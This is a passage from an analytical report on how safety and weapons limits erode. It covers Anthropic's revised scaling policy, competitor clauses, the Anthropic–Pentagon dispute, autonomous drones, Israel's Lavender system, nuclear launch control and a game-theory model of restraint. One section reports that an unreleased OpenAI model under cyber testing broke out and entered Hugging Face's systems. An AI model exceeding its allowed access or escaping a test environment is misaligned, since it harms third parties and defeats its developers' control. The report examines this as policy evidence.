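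Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. The new version (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry measures are stricter, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to delay dangerous work in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. It replaced the general promise with published safety goals, which it says "are not hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review some of these reports.

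Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the new version:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.
- **Politics.** The US government had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety rules.
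- **Safeguards that one company could not build alone.** The research organisation RAND had described a level of security that could stop the most capable states, and judged it "currently not possible".

Anthropic put more weight on its rivals in the policy itself. It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

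Anthropic had loosened smaller parts of the policy before. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that run the models. It argued that the threats in question did not require this, which may be right. But it made the standard easier to meet in the same month that it first had to apply it to a model.

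Critics disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it did, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more sympathetic, arguing that a company should be honest about its constraints and drop commitments it won't follow. The old policy allowed the board to amend it, and Anthropic published the new one, so this was closer to a lawful withdrawal than to a violation. Anthropic had said the policy would change, though few readers would have expected it to drop the central promise.

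Like the five governments that left the landmine treaty, Anthropic changed its policy before the limit became a burden. On 10 February 2026 it announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not reach the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it changed the policy, explaining that it wanted to do so before its models reached the higher levels.

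Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May 2026, none of which restored the promise. The first clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The second strengthened the policy slightly by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company that it consults on policy, request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. The third revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

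### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause is a term in a company's safety policy that lets the company relax a safeguard if its rivals proceed without one. OpenAI added one in April 2025 to its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy under which it classes dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause at the time.

Anthropic's 2025 policy also had one, in a footnote. The table compares both with the general participation clause in the Hague agreements and with Anthropic's 2026 policy, in which Anthropic made rivals' conduct part of the main commitment.

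| Text | What releases the party from its promise | What it may then do |
|---|---|---|
| General participation clause, 1899 and 1907 | A state outside the treaty joins the war | Everyone in that war may ignore the rule |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI rigorously confirms this | Lower its own safeguards in that area, under three conditions |
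| Anthropic, 2025 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Lower its own requirements, while admitting the overall risk and pressing the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic has no significant lead, and lacks strong evidence that all its close rivals have contained the risk | Continue without a duty to delay |

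OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the change only if it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI announces it, and OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the rival's. The old Hague clause had no such minimum.

In another way the Hague clause was stricter, because a declaration of war is public and anyone could see whether the clause applied. A company that wants to use a competitor clause has to judge how well a rival protects its systems, which the rival may keep secret, and nobody outside the company has to agree. OpenAI did promise to confirm the facts and publish its decision, whereas Anthropic's footnote allowed it to act on a forecast.

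The minimum also protects less than it seems to. Suppose two careful companies have safeguards that rate eight out of ten, and a third company releases a dangerous system with safeguards that rate two. Under a clause like OpenAI's, both careful companies could go down to three and still be more protective than the third. OpenAI's first condition is meant to prevent reductions that would make the world much more dangerous. But each company would assess only its own change, and might reasonably find that it added little to a risk that already existed. Anthropic made this argument in its footnote, writing that the increase in risk attributable to the company "would be small". If several companies reason this way, the small increases add up.

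Anthropic's 2026 policy is closer than either earlier clause to the Hague model, in which the rules applied only if every belligerent had joined. One of Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay applies only if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk. In 2025 Anthropic was bound unless a rival's conduct gave it a reason to loosen the rules, whereas it now has to delay only if its rivals are careful or far behind.

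Anthropic did not use its footnote before it replaced the policy. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen".

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it refused to give up two other limits. The US defence department, now also called the Department of War, was already using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In July 2025 it had given Anthropic and three other American AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis for the US Congress, that during later negotiations Anthropic asked the department not to use Claude to control fully autonomous weapons or to carry out mass surveillance of Americans at home.

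Anthropic objected to mass surveillance because such surveillance violates fundamental rights, and to autonomous weapons because today's models are not reliable enough and would endanger soldiers and civilians. The second objection, like Captain Crozier's objection to balloon bombs in 1899, applies to the technology as it stands and could disappear as the technology improves.

The government responded by cutting the company off.

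| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announces that the department will designate the company a supply-chain risk |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the designation under two separate laws. Anthropic challenges both in court |
| 1 May | By this date the department has agreed to use models and services from Google, xAI and six other companies in its classified systems, but not Anthropic's |
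| 12–30 June | The government reportedly restricts exports of two Anthropic models, then lifts the restriction |
| 27 August | A federal court in California rules for Anthropic on one of the two laws |
| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington rules against Anthropic on the other, by two votes to one |

The California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The law in that case covers the risk that an adversary might compromise military systems. The court held that the government had punished Anthropic for constitutionally protected public speech about AI policy.

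The second law is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system, and the Washington court decided the government did not have to show hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government pointed to an agency where Claude would not answer researchers' questions, and to a possible military operation that Anthropic had said would breach its terms of use. The department argued that soldiers might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this concern reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

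The two courts also described the cause of the dispute differently. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the Washington judges concluded that the government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. They held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain the department's operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. On that reasoning, the limits a company builds into a model can themselves make the company a security risk.

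Both rulings still stood in mid-November 2026. The California court's permanent injunction blocks the designation under the first law, but the second law lets the department keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts. Anthropic has challenged the Washington decision. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that government contractors relying on Claude face legal risk and disruption until that challenge succeeds.

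### Pauses after an AI agent broke out of a test

In July 2026 an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI also found that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also kept its largest planned run of that kind of training on hold while it tightened controls on what models could access during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

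These pauses are evidence that a leading company will sometimes slow down even while its rivals continue. They are also consistent with OpenAI's written framework, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI (2026) had said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

But OpenAI paused after a model had already entered another company's systems, and it decided for itself when the pause would end. It later said that it had restarted the large training run on 28 August and begun releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. A delay of a few weeks sets a company back much less than the open-ended pause that Anthropic had promised, which might have lasted until somebody found a way to protect a model against the most capable states.

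### How much did competition matter?

Competition best explains Anthropic's change. The main alternative explanation is that the old rules had become unworkable, and Anthropic has good evidence that this was true of the safeguards. But Anthropic had promised to pause in exactly the case where safeguards were not ready. It could have stopped training when it reached a level of danger it could not manage, much as a submarine captain could let a ship pass. The difficulty of the safeguards made a long pause likely, and Anthropic was unwilling to accept one because it expected others to carry on.

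Unclear thresholds explain even less. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a line, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The uncertainty mainly made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic changed its view of whether pausing alone would make anyone safer. It did not claim that its models had turned out less dangerous than it had feared.

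OpenAI's 2025 decision to stop tracking political persuasion as a danger under its *Preparedness Framework* fits better with a changed view of the risk. OpenAI made the change because it did not think persuasion met the framework's definition of severe harm.

Government demand explains the loosening of OpenAI's military ban and Google's weapons pledge at least as well as competition does. Both companies removed wording that was an obstacle to defence contracts, and Google's models were among those approved for classified systems by May 2026. This does not prove that either company changed its policy to win those contracts. Google had also been willing to give up military revenue in 2018, under pressure from public opinion. Revenue and competition are hard to separate, because a contract that one company refuses usually goes to another.

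Government demand does not explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, even though Trump's order came three days later. The promise was about when Anthropic could train new models, so dropping it gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for in their dispute over how the department could use finished ones.

The history of the promise also suggests that competition doesn't always wear limits down. Anthropic already had competitors when it adopted the policy in 2023, and it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced broadly similar ones within months. Anthropic also introduced the ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for its rivals, at what it called reasonable cost. For more than two years, these limits coexisted with competition, which may have helped them spread.

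The strongest counter-evidence is Anthropic's refusal to change its terms for the Pentagon. It had the same rivals that week, and several of them took the classified work it lost. One difference is probably that Anthropic had less to lose by refusing the Pentagon than by pausing training. It lost a large customer, but it could keep developing models and selling them to others, and Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged after the dispute. A pause would have stopped the work that its position against every competitor depended on.

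## Human control over the use of force in current wars

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, a limit that no treaty or American policy imposed. Once activated, such weapons select and attack targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that American policy does not prohibit developing or using them, contrary to a number of news reports.

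The ordinary laws of war still apply. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, an army must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. These rules limit attacks but don't specify how much of the decision a machine may make.

Most governments endorse, in some form, the principle that people should keep control over the use of force, but it is only an expectation. Human control here means a person's real ability to understand, approve, refuse or stop a decision that a machine proposes or carries out. A soldier who approves every strike has this control only if he has the time and information to refuse some.

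### The American directive

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It requires the armed services to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define that phrase, although it has a long glossary. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for copying the phrase from the old version without clarifying it.

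The phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can also exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to switch a weapon on. The directive turns this into requirements that officials can check:

1. The weapon must work in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts to it.
2. It must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further instructions.
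3. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see what it is doing, and switch its functions on and off.
4. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development, and a similar panel must approve it again before troops receive it.

Weapons that do not need this senior approval include operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", which are most likely to arise during a war.

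The largest exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if a pilot picks out a tank and software steers the drone into it, but autonomous if the pilot sends it to search a field for any tank of a given model.

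The directive covers only weapon systems, so it can leave out software that recommends whom to bomb. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision made the approval process clearer without adding major new limits. The government has since given speed higher priority. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive. The following month, Tan (2026) warned in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need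 an Overhaul* that people still disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant. The deadline fell on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version.

Trump's memorandum requires military AI to be controllable and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An operator who can correct a weapon only after it acts may not be able to prevent the harm from its first mistake.

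### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement. Its chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The experts agreed on what an agreement might contain, but not on whether it should be legally binding.

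They also did not settle what human control requires. In March, ThePrint quoted the draft's central phrase, "context appropriate human judgment and control". The Australian army's professional website, The Cove, sets out the wording that several Western militaries use, and all of it is similarly open to interpretation.

| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
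| NATO, 2021, revised 2024 | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility |
| Britain, 2024 | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Wider British defence policy | "Meaningful human control", through human involvement that suits the context |
| Draft UN text, 2026 | "Context appropriate human judgment and control" |

Each army can decide for itself what is appropriate. The delegates of 1907 similarly left the word "undefended" open to interpretation, and Germany later used it to justify bombing Warsaw. Some delegations wanted the UN draft to be more specific. According to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, some participants complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. One delegation wanted to prohibit any system that was unpredictable or did not allow meaningful human control.

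Support for negotiations grew as the draft developed. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of governments ready to negotiate on the basis of the text rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026.

The UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions are not binding, has voted by large majorities for action on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution by 166 votes to 3, with the United States in favour and Russia against. A year later the vote was 164 to 6, and the United States, which has the most powerful armed forces, had joined the opponents. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in the Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate an agreement, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

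The parties to the 1980 convention held their review conference in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on 21 November. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had urged them to start negotiating a binding protocol. Seven countries, none of them a major military power, proposed doing so: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

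The conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" because the parties had at least agreed to draft a text. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair. Armies can expect no new treaty rule from these talks before 2028.

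LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or would have accepted one. Ukraine's army has some of the strongest reasons to automate its weapons, but Ukraine may have expected that a protocol would still allow drones whose pilots choose the target.

### How jamming pushes drones towards autonomy

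Most attack drones in Ukraine are small, cheap aircraft that carry explosives and crash into their targets. The pressure to automate them builds up in steps:

1. A pilot steers the drone by watching video from its camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio.
2. The enemy jams the link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. The signal also weakens as the drone descends behind trees and buildings, so the pilot often loses it just before impact.
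3. Engineers add a small computer to the drone. The pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works, and the software follows the target's image and steers the drone into it. This is called terminal guidance.
4. If the link fails after that, the attack continues, but the pilot can no longer call it off. He cannot react if civilians appear or the target turns out to be an ambulance.
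5. If jamming cuts the link further away, the pilot never gets close enough to mark a target. The drone can then attack only if its software also finds and chooses one.

Under the Pentagon's definitions, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon only at the fifth step. Each step solves a practical problem that the previous one left, so an army can reach the fifth without ever debating whether to give up human control.

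Both armies also use drones that stay under the pilot's control despite jamming, because they trail a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the signal. The pilot can see the target and change his mind until impact. But the cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits how far the drone can fly. Software avoids these problems but gives the pilot less control.

### What the success rates show

Published estimates suggest that terminal guidance gives a large military advantage. In 2024, Max Makarchuk of Brave1, a Ukrainian government defence technology programme, gave Reuters figures that included a forecast for AI-guided drones. The British researchers Watling and Reynolds (2025) estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Bondar (2025) compared drones with and without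 autonomous navigation in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

| Estimate | Under manual control | With software guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Makarchuk, 2024 | 30–50% hit for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, as a forecast |
| Watling and Reynolds, 2025 | 20–40% reach the target | No figure |
| Bondar, 2025 | 10–20% hit | 70–80% hit |

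An army needs between six and seven drones for each hit at a success rate of 15 per cent, but fewer than one and a half at 75 per cent. This gives a commander who is short of drones and pilots a reason to want the software.

These figures are rough. They do not come from a controlled test in which pilots attacked similar targets under similar jamming, and makers and officials promoting a technology have reason to quote its best results. Bondar's low starting figure also makes the improvement look larger than it would if measured from Makarchuk's figure for most units. Some improvement is plausible, because a drone that can continue without its radio link should hit more often under jamming, but a fourfold or fivefold gain is much less certain.

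Armies' purchases of guidance equipment are easier to confirm than what the equipment does in combat. Auterion, an American-German company, announced in July 2025 that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of that year under a Pentagon contract. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, so the kits would have equipped fewer than 1 percent of them. In this kind of system, the pilot still finds the target and orders the attack.

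Claims about drones that choose their own targets have weaker support. In 2023 the Ukrainian maker of the Saker Scout said its drone had carried out some attacks without a human operator, but nobody independently confirmed this. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could use AI to search for and select targets. Ukrainian specialists had examined its computer, which is good evidence that Russia had fitted the necessary hardware. But examining a wreck seldom reveals whether a person or the software chose the target on its last flight, and Ukraine had an interest in drawing attention to Russian weapons. In November 2026 Anews still reported that public information does not always make clear how far people were involved in individual attacks.

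The evidence suggests that in the drone war people usually choose the targets and software increasingly completes the attack. Some fully autonomous attacks have probably taken place, but the evidence does not show that either army has made them ordinary policy.

### Lavender

In Gaza, the dispute has been about software that helps choose targets before an aircraft takes off. Abraham (2024) described an Israeli system in *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, published by the magazines +972 and Local Call and based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

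According to these officers, Lavender rated people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The army had checked a sample of several hundred people and found the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

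At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days. If the error rate in the sample applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. The officer's 20-second review matters because it was the last chance to find those errors.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system in question as a database that helped analysts compare intelligence sources. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and check that an attack complied with the law.

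In both accounts, Israel used software to combine information about suspected militants. The accounts differ on whether the software identified people as targets and how carefully anyone checked its results. The officers' testimony is detailed, and they had little to gain from admitting such conduct, but outsiders cannot check it against the system's records. If the officers are right, a person approved every strike but had little control over the decision.

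People, rather than software, made some of the most important decisions in their account. Two officers said that commanders allowed the killing of 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking militant. Even a perfectly accurate version of Lavender would not have changed that number.

### AI in American operations in 2026

American forces have also used AI to support operations. Congressional Research Service (2026) cites reports in the Wall Street Journal and Axios that US troops used Claude in the raid on Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, the military also used Anthropic's tools in operations against Iran. Neither source shows that Claude chose a target or launched an attack by itself.

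Bloomberg also reviewed new guidance on how American forces select targets, which the Pentagon had approved in April without an announcement. The guidance says that in current practice "a human initiates actions". It anticipates future AI systems that would initiate actions while people monitor them, and says that the speed of war and enemies' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too much on AI and says that such systems raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. Commanders would remain responsible for obeying the law.

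The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both statements can be true, because the new chapter is about the future. But the use of "human in the loop" could change as the use of "precision bombing" did. American officers came to judge precision bombing by their aiming procedure instead of by how many civilians died. An army could similarly keep a person in the procedure while leaving that person less and less to decide.

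The Pentagon is also reorganising its forces around unmanned weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a later memo set a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The army has orders to speed up delivery of "autonomous fires", unmanned vehicles and other systems by the 2028 fiscal year, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The plans are less clear about how much the Pentagon will let these machines decide than about what it wants to buy. Many of the machines may still have human operators, since the memo mostly describes the command's work as building and using large numbers of cheap unmanned systems.

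### Nuclear launch decisions

Two rival powers, the United States and China, have agreed on a more specific limit for nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use them. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments in 2022. The Lima statement was not a treaty, did not provide for inspections and did not include Russia.

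Congress supported the principle the following month. The annual defence act made it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum also weakened the written policy by rescinding Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security "and associated guidance". That guidance had explicitly banned using AI to remove human involvement from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. The government has not publicly replaced the ban. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though it orders a classified annex. There is no sign that the administration wants to automate a launch, and the policy in the defence act remains.

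In 2025, the United States and Russia also voted against a General Assembly resolution on the dangers of AI in nuclear command systems. This is weak evidence about how either would behave, because a government can oppose a resolution and still agree with its main principle.

The nuclear limit is simpler than the one on autonomous weapons because it concerns one decision that very few people can make. A president also has little reason to want a machine that could start a nuclear war by mistake. But the Lima statement covers only the decision to launch. AI could still be used to interpret radar signals and generate the warning that missiles are coming. A president with only a few minutes to respond might formally make the decision but have no practical way to question that warning.

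### Could automation reduce civilian harm?

Attacks under human control can still be careless. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, because the crew mistook the hospital for another building. The hospital was on the military's list of places not to attack, but the crew did not have the list, and the headquarters that had it failed to stop them. A program that automatically compared the aircraft's target with the list might have prevented the attack.

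Several targeting experts made a similar case to Bloomberg, hoping that software could check planned strikes against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything unusual for a person to review. Bloomberg presented their view after describing a 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children, though it did not report that AI played any part in the strike. A drone with terminal guidance may also be less likely to crash into the wrong place when it loses its signal. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, because it does not need to protect itself.

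These are good reasons to develop some kinds of automation, but most of them do not require removing the person from the decision. A system that warns an officer about a hospital gives him more control, because he knows more when he decides. The case for letting a machine attack on its own depends on whether it can recognise civilians reliably in conditions its designers did not foresee, which is much harder to test.

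Automation may also increase the number of attacks. Suppose officers working by hand approve 1,000 targets and 20 per cent are wrong, while officers using software approve 10,000 and 10 per cent are wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of wrong targets rises from 200 to 1,000. According to the new American targeting guidance, AI is expected to increase the pace of operations, so a lower error rate would not by itself show that civilians were safer.

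### Collapse, reinterpretation or a norm not yet formed?

The norm has not yet formed for autonomous weapons in general. Governments broadly agree that people should keep some control, but they have not agreed which conduct this rules out. The votes in the General Assembly and the experts' consensus show that many states want a norm, and these efforts may produce one. At present, an army could send a drone to find and attack any tank in a given area, and its government could still say that a commander had exercised appropriate judgement in choosing the area and time.

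The norm cannot have collapsed, because states have not agreed on which practice to forbid. The spread of drones in Ukraine is better evidence that a limit will be hard to establish later. Once an army has trained its units and built its factories around weapons that choose their own targets, a ban will require it to give up much more than it would today.

However, reinterpretation more accurately describes what has happened to an older and narrower expectation, that a person decides whom to attack. The Pentagon still affirms this expectation while planning for systems that a person would only monitor. Israel's army also affirms it but, by its own officers' account, reduced the decision to 20 seconds. Neither government has announced that it is giving up human control, but either could lose it without such an announcement.

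## The conditions under which the limits broke

Governments and companies mostly gave up limits when they expected a large gain or feared that a rival would gain if they did not. Of the eight conditions in the table, only this one was at least partly present every time a limit broke. But it was also partly present in 1939–1945, when the main belligerents kept to the limit on using gas against each other.

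The balloon column covers the refusal to renew the ban in 1907, and the last column covers Anthropic's promise to pause training.

| Condition | Balloons, 1907 | Submarines, 1917 | Submarines, 1939–1941 | City bombing, 1940–1945 | Gas, 1915 | Gas, 1939–1945 (held) | Landmines, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High expected gain at a moment of stalemate or fear | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
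| A rule the technology could not follow | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| A limit of degree without a clear threshold | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Accidents or disputed first breaches | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Victims unable to retaliate in kind | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Organisations already prepared for the forbidden use | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
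| An expiry or exit clause | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No outside power able to punish | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. No case gets a full "yes" for a rule that was impossible to follow with the technology, because countries could always comply, even if that meant letting a ship pass or stopping the bombing. Compliance was impossible only if a country also wanted the benefits of breaking the rule, so this condition largely depends on the first one.

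Accidents and disputed breaches happened both where limits broke and where the limit on gas held. Exit clauses also existed in both cases. Many governments had reserved the right to use gas if an enemy did, and naval treaties had similar terms. In 1936 Britain, France and the United States limited the size of their navies, but Scharre and Lamberth note that an "escalator clause", much like a competitor clause, would raise the limits if Japan did not sign.

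Within a single war, the victims' ability to retaliate often affected whether limits held. Early in World War II, while German forces were bombing Poland, Hitler told them not to provoke an air war with Britain. Poland made only one air attack on Germany, against a factory at Ohlau. Scharre and Lamberth think this weakness probably influenced Germany more than the legal argument that Warsaw was defended. In the Anthropic case, the promise mainly protected the public, which could not retaliate in kind.

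### Restraint as a repeated game

Game theory offers a simple model of how fear of retaliation can sustain a limit. Two enemies choose every month whether to keep to the limit or break it. If both keep it, each receives a benefit R. If both break it, each receives P, which is smaller. If only one side breaks it, that side receives T, the largest of the three, for that month.

The weight d, between 0 and 1, measures how much a side values next month compared with this one. If d is 0.6, a benefit next month is worth 60 per cent of the same benefit now, and a benefit in two months is worth 36 per cent. Each side keeps to the limit until the other breaks it, then ignores it for the rest of the war. A government can compare its two options as follows:

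1. If it keeps to the limit, it receives R every month. The total value is R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d).
2. If it breaks the limit now, it receives T this month and P every month after that. The total value is T + dP/(1 − d).
3. Restraint holds if the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A government whose d is 0.6 keeps to the limit, because restraint is worth 7.5 to it and breaking the limit is worth 6.5. If T rises to 9, the threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75. Restraint is still worth 7.5 to the same government, but breaking the limit is now worth 10.5, so the government breaks the limit even though it is just as patient as before and its enemy has done nothing new.

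In January 1917 every term in this formula favoured breaking the limit. Holtzendorff's forecast that Britain would ask for peace within five months made T very large. He also believed Germany would be ruined unless it won before August, so later months counted for little and d was low. Because Britain was already blockading Germany, continued restraint seemed hardly better than an unlimited war at sea, which put R close to P. Hindenburg made much the same point when he said that Germany's situation could not get any worse. If R falls from 3 to 2 while T is 9, the threshold rises to 0.875. If R falls all the way to P, the threshold is 1, and a government that values the future even slightly less than the present will break the limit.

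The model has only two players, but the heaviest punishment for Germany's decision in 1917 came from the United States, which had been neutral. It also assumes that governments know in advance what they will gain by breaking the limit, but Germany relied on Holtzendorff's forecast of T, which was wrong. Suppose a government with a d of 0.6 believes that T is 9 when it is really 5. It breaks the limit expecting 10.5 but gets 6.5, when holding back would have brought it 7.5.

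The model also treats each country as one person who sees everything the enemy does. But Germany's leaders had argued for two years about submarines, and governments often could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack. *Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009), a technical companion to Morrow's work on the laws of war, splits the problem into three models, one of which covers soldiers facing each other on the battlefield, whose conduct their governments only partly control.

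In the model, a high enough d makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each side expects the other to break the limit, both will break it, and neither can do better by holding back alone. For the limit to hold, each side needs a reason to expect the other to keep it.

### Clear thresholds

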